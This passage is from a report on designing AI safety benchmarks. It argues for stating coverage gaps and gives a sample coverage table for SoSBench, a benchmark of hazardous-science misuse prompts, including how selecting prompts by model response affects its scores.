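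The results also support labelling items by type as well as topic, since three types predicted the responses about as well as seven topics did. When the results for two topics rise and fall together, a designer might report a single rate for them but should still keep items on both, because the next generation of models may treat them differently.

Analyzing models' responses to a benchmark cannot reveal a category that has no items. The analysis starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each item, and a missing category has no columns. Wang and colleagues found that HarmBench has no items on privacy or on suicide and self-harm, but Stewart and colleagues could not have discovered either gap by testing more models.

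### A coverage statement

Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, or 34 per cent, explicitly state their blind spots. Bean and colleagues recommend that designers state the scope of what they measure and acknowledge what they leave out. A short table is enough for this. Here is one for SoSBench, based on the description by Jiang and colleagues:

| Part of the statement | Entry for SoSBench |
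|---|---|
| Claim | How often a model gives help that violates policy on these 3,000 prompts, not how often users receive such help |
| Target population | Text requests to misuse hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry, medicine, pharmacology, physics or psychology |
| Categories and weights | Six fields with 500 prompts each, so each field has a sixth of the weight |
| Source of the topics | Hazard lists and rules from the US government, the United Nations and other international bodies |
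| Source of the wording | Templates from AdvBench and from the team, which GPT-4o-mini then varied |
| Selection by response | Excludes material on which none of three small models gave a harmful response |
| Outside the population | Other sciences, images and audio, and systems with search or other tools |
| Inside the population but possibly missing | Hazards that other countries regulate but the chosen lists omit |
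| Coverage checks | Labels for type of risk, based on seven developers' policies; a map against two older benchmarks |
| For the designers to add | Leftover share and unseen share in a fresh sample, with its source and date; omissions that outside experts named |

The entry on selection affects how to read the score. Jiang and colleagues excluded prompts that the small models handled safely, expecting stronger models to refuse them too or to lack the knowledge to answer. This makes the benchmark better at finding failures but, like other ways of selecting prompts by model response, it probably raises the measured rate, which was 20.4 per cent for GPT-5.
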